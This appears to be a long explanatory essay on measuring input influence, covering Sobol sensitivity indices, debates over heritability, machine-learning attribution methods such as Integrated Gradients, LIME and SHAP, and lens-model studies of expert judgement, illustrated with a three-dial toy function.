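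We could do all this on paper because we know the machine's formula. For a large model, an analyst estimates the indices just by running the model, and Sobol′ regards the algorithm for doing so as the main breakthrough in his earlier work. To estimate dial 1's total index, the analyst starts from a random setting such as (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), where the display shows 0.5. Moving only dial 1 to another random position, say −0.3, changes the display to −0.14. Half the squared difference is about 0.2. After thousands of repetitions from new random settings, the average of these values will be close to 1/9, and dividing that by the total variance gives the index.

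Every step of this procedure changes just one input, so changing one input at a time is acceptable as long as the analyst does it from many starting points.

### What the indices are good for

Suppose the dials stand for uncertain quantities in a model, and there is enough money to measure one of them accurately. Dial 3 has the highest first-order index, since knowing its position removes 3/7 of the variance on average. With enough money for two measurements, the best choice is dials 1 and 2, which together remove 4/7. Measuring dial 3 and one of the others still removes only 3/7. The best pair doesn't include the best single dial, so an analyst can't just choose the dials with the highest first-order indices.

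The total index is the right one for deciding which inputs can be held fixed. Dial 1 has a first-order index of 0, but fixing it would cause a large error. Sobol′ proved that wherever an analyst fixes an input, the average squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at least as large as that input's total index. For dial 1, that is at least 4/7. He also proved a limit on how large the error is likely to be when an input is fixed at a random point in its range. If the input's total index is 1%, for example, there is at least an even chance that the error stays below 3%.

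Measuring influence is useful because models often have many inputs that hardly matter. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper on the field, refers to the "sparsity of factors" principle, a rule of thumb that only a few inputs have much influence on any particular output.

A gap between an input's total and first-order indices is a sign that it interacts with at least one other input, and an index for each pair of inputs can help identify which. To find out where in their ranges the inputs matter, analysts sort the runs by output and look at which settings produced the outputs they care about. The online textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* calls this factor mapping. On the machine, every reading above 1 comes from a setting where dials 1 and 2 are both more than halfway out from the centre, on the same side, which nobody could work out from the indices.

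### What analysts do in practice

Good global methods have been available for decades, but many modellers don't use them. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) searched for recent papers on sensitivity analysis in 19 subject areas and took the twenty most cited in each. They discarded some that had no relevant analysis, which left 280. Of these, 41% used a global sensitivity analysis, 34% varied one input at a time, and the other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model, for which varying one input at a time would have been fine.

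It is hard to give a single failure rate because many papers don't make clear whether their model is linear. The reviewers' figures range from just over 20%, if every unclear model is assumed to be linear, to as much as 65%. The reviewers have long advocated global methods, but they chose highly cited papers because they expected these to be at least as rigorous as the rest of their field, so ordinary practice may well be worse.

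Global methods are much more common in some fields than in others. More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used them, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. Medical researchers often vary all the inputs together to measure how uncertain the result is, then vary them one at a time to find which inputs cause the uncertainty. They could get at least a rough ranking from the first set of runs by plotting the output against each input.

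Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons for the bad habits. Some researchers lack the statistical training, and others copy what they find in well-known papers. Models are more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, although this also makes a global analysis a good way to find bugs. A proper analysis can also be embarrassing, because a client who has paid for a cost-benefit study may not want to hear that the project could bring either large gains or large losses.

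More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists, at least in some fields. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on "real options", a way of valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Of these, 66% varied one input at a time and 22% varied two, while only four papers used a global method. Most tested no more than five inputs. The review covered only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis in their title, abstract or keywords, which most papers in the field don't. Battery researchers also still rely heavily on the one-at-a-time method, according to *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), which applies a global method to a standard battery model.

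In conference slides on 160 global sensitivity analyses in environmental modelling, Pianosi points out that the analyses have not become more complex in line with the growth in computing power, and concludes that the computation needed to run models isn't the only obstacle.

### Do shares of variance measure causes?

Even when an analyst does everything right, her sensitivity indices depend on the input ranges she chose. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied several global methods to three simulators. They found that the methods mostly ranked the inputs similarly, but that the choice of ranges was critical.

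If someone restricts the machine's dial 2 to positions between 0 and 1 and changes nothing else, dial 1's first-order index rises from 0 to 3/7, and dial 2's total index falls from 4/7 to 1/7. Dial 1's index changes even though dial 1 works as before and has the same range.

This point was central to Lewontin's 1974 attack on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. That share holds only for the population's present mix of genes and environments. Lewontin argued that a trait could have a heritability of 1 in some population today and a simple change in the environment could still alter it completely. A high heritability therefore doesn't mean, as people had assumed, that changing the environment would do little good.

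He also attacked the common idea that the genetic share is the amount by which the variation would shrink if everyone had the same genes. Sometimes the variation would grow. The same can happen with the machine. Fixing dial 1 at 1 raises the variance of the output from 7/36 to 15/36, because dial 2 then always has its full effect, while fixing dial 1 at 0 lowers the variance to 3/36. Dial 1's first-order index is 0 because it averages these changes over all the settings at which we might fix the dial, and they cancel out.

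Lewontin wanted geneticists to study what he called the norm of reaction, a table of how each genotype turns out in each environment. He plotted one using Dobzhansky and Spassky's measurements of how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed. The larvae that survived best at one temperature didn't survive best at another, so no single ranking of the chromosomes held at all three.

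He allowed one exception. If the effects of genes and environment simply add up, then a genetic difference has the same effect in every environment, and the analysis of variance can reveal something general about how the causes work. (The shares themselves still depend on the ranges. Dial 3 only ever adds to the output, yet if we halve its range, its share falls from 3/7 to 3/19.)

Lewontin's critics accept much of this. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, agrees that it makes no sense to say how much of one person's weight is due to genes, but argues that heritability is still evidence about causes. We believe that smoking causes cancer because the two are correlated even after researchers control for other explanations, and because changing how much people smoke would change how many of them get cancer. A heritability above zero suggests a similar link between genetic differences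 and differences in a trait, as long as genes and environment don't interact strongly and aren't correlated. For example, if a society kept red-haired children out of school, genes for red hair would predict low test scores, even though discrimination caused the low scores.

The condition about interaction is a weak point. Lewontin had already warned that a small measured interaction proves little, because a population that has lived in a narrow range of environments will usually show less interaction than it would across the whole range. Egeland's argument also supports only the claim that genes make *some* difference, which is much weaker than what a share of 50% suggests.

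Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, seems to give the best reply. He accepts that a share of variance holds only for a particular population, but argues that it can still be causal, because most causal claims in biology and the social sciences also depend on background conditions. For example, whether sunlight or genes make more difference to who gets skin cancer depends on how much each varies among the people in question. Rejecting heritability for this reason would mean rejecting many other causal claims, so Bourrat advises keeping heritability claims and stating the population each applies to.

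This argument works for carefully worded claims, such as "In this population, under these conditions, differences in X are responsible for this much of the differences in Y", which can be true statements about causes. But it doesn't justify using heritability to predict what would happen if the conditions changed, which is the use Lewontin criticised. Bourrat, in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, also concedes that the usual analysis of variance estimates heritability incorrectly when genes and environment interact or vary together.

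Someone analysing a computer model is in a much better position than a geneticist studying people, because she sets the inputs herself and can make them independent. She can also widen an input's range and rerun the model to see whether the ranking changes, which nobody can do with a human population. Her indices do measure causal influence within the model, but only over the ranges she has stated, so she will have to recalculate them if somebody later restricts dial 2.

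## How do machine-learning methods divide a prediction among its inputs?

Suppose someone puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another. Over ten years, each dollar in the first grows to $1.05 and each dollar in the second grows to $10, so she ends up with $105,000 and $10,000. The second investment matters almost ten times as much when she is deciding where to put one more dollar, but more than 90% of her $115,000 came from the first.

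Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use this example to distinguish two kinds of attribution: slopes, which describe how changing an input would change the output, and shares, which describe how much each input contributed to it. The two are easy to confuse, for instance by assuming that increasing an input with a large positive share would raise the output further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for flexible models, some of the most popular kinds of share can be no better than guessing at predicting such effects.

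### From slopes to shares

The simplest attribution for an image classifier measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model that scores a picture by a weighted sum of its pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A neural network is much more complicated, but it behaves roughly like a weighted sum near any one picture, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and displayed the sizes as an image, in which the brightest points are the pixels where a small change affects the score most.

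These maps contain information about where the object is, even though the network was trained only on labels such as "dog", without the dog's position marked. Yet when the researchers used the maps to find objects in a 2013 competition, they failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with more information.

To turn slopes into shares, we can multiply each one by the value of its input:

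xi × ∂f/∂xi

For the investments this gives 105,000 and 10,000, which is exactly right. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) used the product because it made the maps much clearer, and pointed out that it estimates how far the output would fall if the input were zero. (Ancona and colleagues warn that some of the extra sharpness may simply come from the photograph, since the method multiplies by it.)

Gradient times input assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero. This fails for f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, but the output is 1 and would be 0 if x were 0. This problem is called saturation. For example, a credit model's output might stop rising once savings reach 20,000. An applicant with 40,000 would then get an attribution of zero for her savings, although she might not have got the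 loan without them.

Interactions between inputs cause a different problem. With all three dials at 1, the machine that computes x1·x2 + ½·x3 shows 1½. The gradient is (1, 1, ½), and multiplying it by the inputs changes nothing because they are all 1, so the attributions add up to 2½. Setting one dial at a time to zero and recording the drop gives the same numbers. Setting either dial 1 or dial 2 to zero removes the whole product, so both methods count the product twice.

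### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages each input's slope along the way, then multiplies the average by how far that input has moved:

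(xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1.

With a baseline of zero, the machine's three dials rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for dial 1 equals the position of dial 2, which averages ½ as the dials rise. The slope for dial 2 equals the position of dial 1, so it also averages ½. The slope for dial 3 is ½ throughout. The attributions are therefore (½, ½, ½), which add up to the 1½ on the display.

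Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to the model's output minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues thought this especially useful when the size of the output matters, as it does when a model sets an insurance premium. The method also takes little computation, between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per prediction.

### LIME

Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients, which rules out models such as collections of decision trees, and it scores whatever inputs the model uses. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method designed to work on any classifier and give explanations in terms people could recognise. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for altered copies of one input.

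For a photograph, LIME makes the copies by greying out random patches of similar pixels. It then looks for the weighted sum g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

In this formula, f(z) is the model's output for the copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. The user also limits how many patches can have a non-zero weight, to keep the explanation short. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

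Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Nobody could have seen this from the accuracy figure alone. But LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the pieces it divides the input into. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, greying out patches won't reveal the reason.

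LIME's weights also depend on how quickly π(z) shrinks. Setting each of the machine's dials to 0 or 1 gives eight possible copies. If LIME counts only the copies closest to the original, it gives the dials (1, 1, ½), just as the gradient does. If it counts all eight equally, it gives them (½, ½, ½) and adds a constant of −¼, so with every dial at 1 the fitted sum is 1¼, while the machine shows 1½. LIME can therefore produce something like a slope or something like a share, depending on a setting that is easy to overlook.

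### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explained a prediction as a constant plus one number per input. To choose those numbers in a principled way, they adapted a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint cost or gain among several players. They called their version SHAP.

SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. That change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Three dials can be added in six orders. In three of them, dial 1 comes before dial 2 and gets no credit, because their product is still zero. In the other three, it comes after dial 2 and gets a credit of 1, so its average is ½. Dial 2's average is also ½, by the same reasoning. Dial 3 gets ½ in every order. SHAP with a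 baseline of zero therefore gives (½, ½, ½), the same as Integrated Gradients.

For n inputs, the attribution of input i is

Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S arrive before i.

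Lundberg and Lee also showed how to get these values from LIME's procedure. If we replace LIME's weights with a particular set, the fitted numbers are the Shapley values. These weights force the fitted sum to match the model's output when every input is present and when none is. This method is useful because the full calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and following a single order through them takes 10,000 runs of the model, so analysts take a sample.

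### Compared with what?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both need a baseline, and changing it can alter the result completely. The table shows what each method gives for the machine with every dial at 1, and they agree on every row.

| Baseline | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1½ |

If the baseline sets every dial to −1, the product x1·x2 is 1 at both the start and the end, so dials 1 and 2 get no credit for it. If the baseline already has dial 2 at 1, dial 1 gets all the credit for the product.

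A baseline of zero often isn't neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that includes a person's gender as a number. The attributions depend on which gender is coded as zero, which is an arbitrary choice. Using the average person as the baseline removes this dependence, but someone of average height then gets an attribution of zero for height, however heavily the model relies on it.

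Sundararajan and colleagues considered a black image the natural baseline for object recognition. But their formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if the model is recognising a black cat. Sarpong and Commey write that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image.

Choosing the baseline can also be an advantage. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that an applicant refused a loan may want to hear only about things she can change. If the baseline uses her own age, age gets no share, just as dial 2 got none in the last row of the table. The explanation is then narrower, and a reader who doesn't know the baseline might conclude that the model ignores age.

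### Leaving an input out

SHAP requires the model's output with some inputs missing, but most models can't run without all their inputs. One solution is to replace each missing input with a fixed baseline value. The marginal version instead uses values from randomly chosen people in the data and averages the resulting outputs. The conditional version also averages, but only over people who match the applicant on the inputs that are present.

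When the inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how badly they can disagree when the inputs are correlated. Their model has two inputs and outputs the first, so f = x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The average output is therefore ½, and we want to explain why the output is 1 when both inputs are 1.

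In the marginal version, learning x1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1 and learning x2 changes nothing, so x1 gets ½ and x2 gets 0. In the conditional version, learning that x2 is 1 also reveals that x1 is 1, so whichever input comes first gets the whole ½. Averaging the two orders gives each input ¼, even though the model doesn't use x2.

Janzing and colleagues think this is a mistake. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, and changing x2 would not change the output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one only as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right method, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve it.

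The conditional version can mislead someone checking a model for bias. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that it may give a large score to an input the rules forbid the model to use, even when the model doesn't use it. They also trained a simple model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, but the conditional version gave the other seven non-zero scores as well.

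They found another problem when the method matches people exactly. If no other patient has exactly the same weight, blood pressure or any other measurement, then any single measurement identifies her. Whichever measurement is considered first gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives each one the same share, whatever the model does. Analysts can avoid this by accepting approximate matches, but the results then depend on how close a match has to be.

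There is also a case for the conditional version. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcodes, which correlate closely with it. An auditor may want to know that ethnicity still predicts who gets a loan, but the marginal version would give it a score of zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious difficulties on both sides. The conditional version requires another model of how the inputs are related. The marginal version feeds the model combinations that may be absent from its training data, such as a very tall person who weighs very little. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours the conditional version, arguing that the marginal one puts too much emphasis on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data.

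The marginal version seems better for finding out which inputs the program uses, and the conditional version for finding out which facts about a person help predict the output. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version as the default for tables of data, with a discussion of the conditional version where the inputs are related for a structural reason. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, filling in the missing inputs according to how the known ones would affect them in the real world. This requires the analyst to know what causes what outside the program.

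### Is an equal split a fact?

Even with the baseline settled and the inputs independent, it is unclear what "dial 1 contributed ½" means. The philosopher Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because one law describes how mass produces a gravitational force and another describes how charge produces an electrical force, so a physicist can calculate each force and compare them.

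Dial 3 is like one of these forces, because we can work out its ½ without knowing how the other dials are set. But dials 1 and 2 interact, and no step in the machine's working produces a ½ that belongs to dial 1, just as no part of Lewontin's wall belongs to the man who mixed the mortar.

The best defence of the equal split is that it follows from four rules that are hard to reject. The first is completeness. The second, often called "dummy", is that an input the function doesn't depend on gets zero. Under the third, linearity, if a function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Under the fourth, symmetry, two inputs get equal shares if they are interchangeable in the function and have the same value as each other in both the actual input and the baseline.

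These four rules allow only one division for the machine, (½, ½, ½). By linearity, we can deal with x1·x2 and ½·x3 separately. Dials 1 and 2 have no effect on ½·x3, so they get no credit for it, and by completeness dial 3 gets the full ½. Dial 3 has no effect on x1·x2, so dials 1 and 2 share the remaining 1, and by symmetry they share it equally.

But only symmetry makes the split equal. If we always add the dials in the order 1, 2, 3 instead of averaging over orders, the result is (0, 1, ½), which satisfies the other three rules. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that their properties made a separate symmetry rule unnecessary, and Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with a similar fixed order. Symmetry is reasonable when two friends split a bill, because neither has a reason to pay more. For the machine, though, having no reason to favour either dial is different from having found that the two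 contributed equally.

Symmetry also doesn't help when the inputs have different values. Suppose a workshop has one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels, and the output is the number of bicycles it can build, which is the smaller of the two numbers. Integrated Gradients starts from zero and increases both stocks in proportion, so frames are always in short supply and the frame gets all the credit. With SHAP, whichever input is added second completes the bicycle, so the frame and the wheels get ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use a minimum function to describe this case, admit that the choice between the two answers is "somewhat subjective".

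Both methods satisfy all four rules. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, infinitely many others also do when inputs can vary continuously, so further rules are needed to single one out. One rule that leads to the Shapley method is that if a function never falls as an input rises, raising that input must never lower its share. One that leads to Integrated Gradients is that if a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the shares must be proportional to the inputs. For example, (x1 + x2)³ is 216 when x1 is 5 and x2 is 1. Integrated Gradients divides this into shares of 180 and 36, in the ratio five to one, while the Shapley method gives 170 and 46.

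*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the general strategy as stipulating properties until, in some cases, only one method satisfies them all. A proof of uniqueness is valuable because users can see exactly what they are accepting. It can't show that any quantity already in the machine has the stipulated properties. Splitting an interaction equally therefore looks like a convention, though a well-motivated one. An analyst who doesn't want to adopt it can report ½ for dial 3 and 1 for dials 1 and 2 together, though both figures still depend on the baseline. Reporting dials 1 and 2 together leaves their interaction visible, much as a gap between first-order and total Sobol indices does.

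### When attributions disagree

Ancona and colleagues compared several methods, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and removing one input at a time, and proved that they all give the same attributions if the model is linear and the baseline is zero. For other models, no method can capture every interaction with one number per input.

They illustrated this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They deleted pixels from a picture of a zero, starting with those a method scored highest, and watched the network's score for "zero" change. At first the score changed faster when they followed the ranking made by removing each pixel on its own. After about 20 pixels, it changed more when they followed Integrated Gradients. Removing each pixel on its own measures its effect alone, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels, so which method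 is more accurate depends on how many pixels someone means to delete.

The attribution can also depend on the settings used within one method. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores focused on the main subject only if the squares were large. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines the same problem in models that detect floods from radar images, where the attribution can change depending on what is covered and what replaces it.

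*GRANITE* (2026) traces the disagreement between methods to interactions and to the choice between marginal and conditional versions, then searches for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. On the machine, if we kept dial 2 close to 1, the rest would behave almost like x1 + ½·x3, and the methods would mostly agree. Finding such regions seems more useful than averaging the conflicting scores, because it shows users where they can trust a simple ranking.

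Disagreement can also come from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared attributions for different models that had made the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of their three most important inputs, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. The first figure includes small differences, such as two models swapping their third- and fourth-placed inputs. But the consequences can be serious. If sex is among the top three inputs for only one model, a fairness audit might flag only that model, although both made the same decision about the same person. The models really do work differently, so the attribution methods aren't at fault here.

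Agreement between methods does not show that they are right, either. *Feature salience* (2026) tested several methods on images, some with watermarks and some that the researchers had made lighter or darker. With few exceptions, lighter areas got higher scores and darker areas got lower ones. Whether the watermark helped to classify the image accounted for at most 3% of the variation in its scores. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding so that watermarks had low pixel values instead of high ones, most methods gave the watermarks lower scores instead of higher ones. One likely reason is that many methods multiply by the distance from a black baseline, which favours bright pixels.

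*XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods the way programmers unit-test software, using small cases where the correct result is known. This works well when a model plainly ignores an input, at least for methods that are supposed to show which inputs the model uses. When a model multiplies two inputs, whoever writes the test must first decide what the correct attribution is, so the test again depends on a convention.

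Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone publishing attributions. It includes the baseline, the treatment of absent inputs, which of the model's outputs the scores refer to, whether an "input" is a pixel, a patch or a word, and how many samples the method used. It also includes whether scrambling the model's parameters changes the scores, as it should if the scores reflect what the model has learned. One of their example reports, a single paragraph on a credit model, includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the marginal version may understate their joint effect.

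The checklist is only a proposal, and researchers could complete every item and still use a baseline that doesn't suit their readers. But a completed checklist would let readers work out whether two rankings conflict because they describe different models or because researchers asked different questions about the same one. When methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise holding the baseline and other settings constant before comparing them.

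## Is human intuition a weighting of cues?

Researchers can study a person's intuition by fitting a weighted sum of cues to judgements she has already made, much as LIME does with a classifier. Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, proposed the idea long before LIME, in a 1923 article about what goes on in a corn judge's mind. Psychologists used it in the 1950s and 1960s to study clinicians and other professionals. Their results are strong evidence that expert judgement often behaves like a weighted sum, but much weaker evidence that experts actually weigh cues when they judge.

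### The lens model

A cue is a piece of information, such as an applicant's test score, that a person uses to make a judgement. The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought of cues as a lens between a person and something she can't observe directly, such as how well the applicant will do. Her accuracy depends on how well the cues' relationship to her judgement matches their relationship to the outcome.

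To measure her side of the lens, researchers use a method called policy capturing. They show her many cases described by the same cues, ask for a numerical judgement of each, and use regression to find the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to her answers. Each cue's number in that sum is its decision weight, an estimate of how strongly the cue affects her judgements. If the researchers also know how the cases turned out, they can fit a second weighted sum to the outcomes and compare the two. The "lens model equation" does this:

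ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Every symbol is a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Her accuracy, ra, is the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes. Re measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes, and Rs measures how well another weighted sum of them predicts her judgements. G is the correlation between the two sums. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is positive if, for example, she has noticed a real interaction between two cues.

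Suppose we replace her with her own weighted sum. The sum always gives the same answer to the same case, so Rs becomes 1 and the accuracy is G × Re. We lose anything that C contributed, but her inconsistency no longer lowers the accuracy.

### Replacing the judge with her own weights

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether this exchange is worth making. He used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered more than any single score, so this should have been a hard task for a weighted sum.

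The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical clinician's weighted sum. The improvement was small, but 25 of the 29 clinicians were less accurate than their own sums. When Goldberg fitted each sum to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the sum was still more accurate than the clinician 72% of the time.

The typical clinician's figures show where the improvement comes from. With G at 0.68, Re at 0.46 and Rs at 0.77, the first part of the equation comes to 0.24, and the part with C adds about 0.05. Removing the clinician's inconsistency raises the first part to 0.31, an increase slightly larger than the 0.05 lost from the part with C.

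Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, so they don't always rate the same profile the same way. A weighted sum applies their strategy without the lapses. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also cancels out many lapses, and the averaged ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A weighted sum fitted to those averages reached 0.33. The difference is tiny, but it fits the clinicians' belief that the patterns contained something a weighted sum would miss.

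### Almost any weights will do

The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first agreed that a weighted sum captures an expert's sound principles and leaves out her erratic behaviour. Then he wondered whether the expert's weights mattered. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes how he asked an assistant to program weighted sums in which each weight had a sensible sign but a random size. They made 10,000 of these for each task. Dawes was astonished by how well the sums did, and wrote "I was wrong" about his earlier explanation.

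*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the following correlations with the true outcomes. In the last task, people learned to estimate values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses based on their size, shape and greyness.

| Task | Judges | Judges' own weights | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
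| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did clearly better than the judges' own weights in two tasks, about equally well in two, and worse with the ellipses. Giving every cue the same weight was best in all five. (The 0.19 for the admissions committee in the fourth row rests on only 23 students.)

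This happens because quite large changes to the weights often make little difference to a sum. If X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives more weight to a different cue. The correlation is even higher when the cues tend to rise and fall together, as school grades and test scores do. A judge could therefore be badly wrong about how much each cue matters, and a sum using her weights would still predict well.

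Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. They recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a regression on the recorded features did. In the terms of sensitivity analysis, the doctors seem to have known which inputs to keep and which to ignore, but not how much each remaining input mattered.

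Later reviews suggest that judges' weighted sums usually beat the judges. The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, compared with 0.64 for their weighted sums. The published version (2008) used a slightly different collection of 249 tasks from 86 papers and again found that people's accuracy was fairly high on average.

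The 0.64 is probably somewhat too high. It comes from multiplying G by Re, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that the only real test is to try the weighted sums on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticises earlier reviews for not correcting properly for measurement error and similar problems.

The sums had less of an advantage over people with more expertise, and over people who had to find the cues themselves instead of being given a list. In tasks with more than three cues, people who found their own had an average accuracy of 0.62, against 0.46 for people who were given them. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that the first group used information the researchers had left out of their equations. This is an important limit on the method, since people can also judge from things that aren't listed as numbers, as a cook does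 when feeling that a batter is too stiff.

### A good fit proves little

Dawes called weighted sums "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit the data too easily. In his view, the close fit between a weighted sum and people's judgements is therefore little evidence that people work by adding up weighted cues.

He and Bernard Corrigan worked out why in 1974. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) summarises their two conditions for a good fit: more of a cue always points towards more of the outcome (or always towards less), and the measurements contain some error. Most of the tasks psychologists had studied met both conditions, so the good fit may result from the properties of weighted sums rather than from how people make judgements.

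The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value as i×j + j×k + i×k, where i, j and k are its size, shape and greyness. Every term is an interaction, so no cue contributes to the value by itself. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three cues had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

We can get the same effect from the three-dial machine. Suppose a person's judgements follow x1·x2 + ½·x3 exactly. If the dials range from −1 to 1, the best weighted sum accounts for only 3/7 of the variation in her judgements, and a researcher would realise something was missing. But if the researcher uses only settings between 0 and 1, turning up dial 1 or dial 2 never lowers the output. The best weighted sum is then ½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½·x3 − ¼, which accounts for 90% of the variation (a correlation of 0.95). If she were also a little inconsistent, as people are, it would be hard to tell that she was multiplying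 the settings of dials 1 and 2.

Paul Hoffman, who helped to introduce the method, had already warned in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) that even a formula that predicted someone's judgements perfectly would not reveal her mental process. For positive cues, X + Y always equals √(X² + Y² + 2XY), so we can't tell from her judgements which of the two she calculates, if she calculates either. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. Hoffman thought a formula for someone's judgements was similarly correct but incomplete.

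He didn't consider this a serious drawback, because a model that predicts well is good enough for many scientific purposes, but it is one for anyone who wants to know whether intuition *is* a weighting of cues. Slovic and colleagues mention experiments in which regression described people's judgements well even though they were often averaging the cues instead of adding them. The difference matters when someone learns a new fact. If a brilliant reference is followed by a merely good one, an applicant's total goes up but her average goes down.

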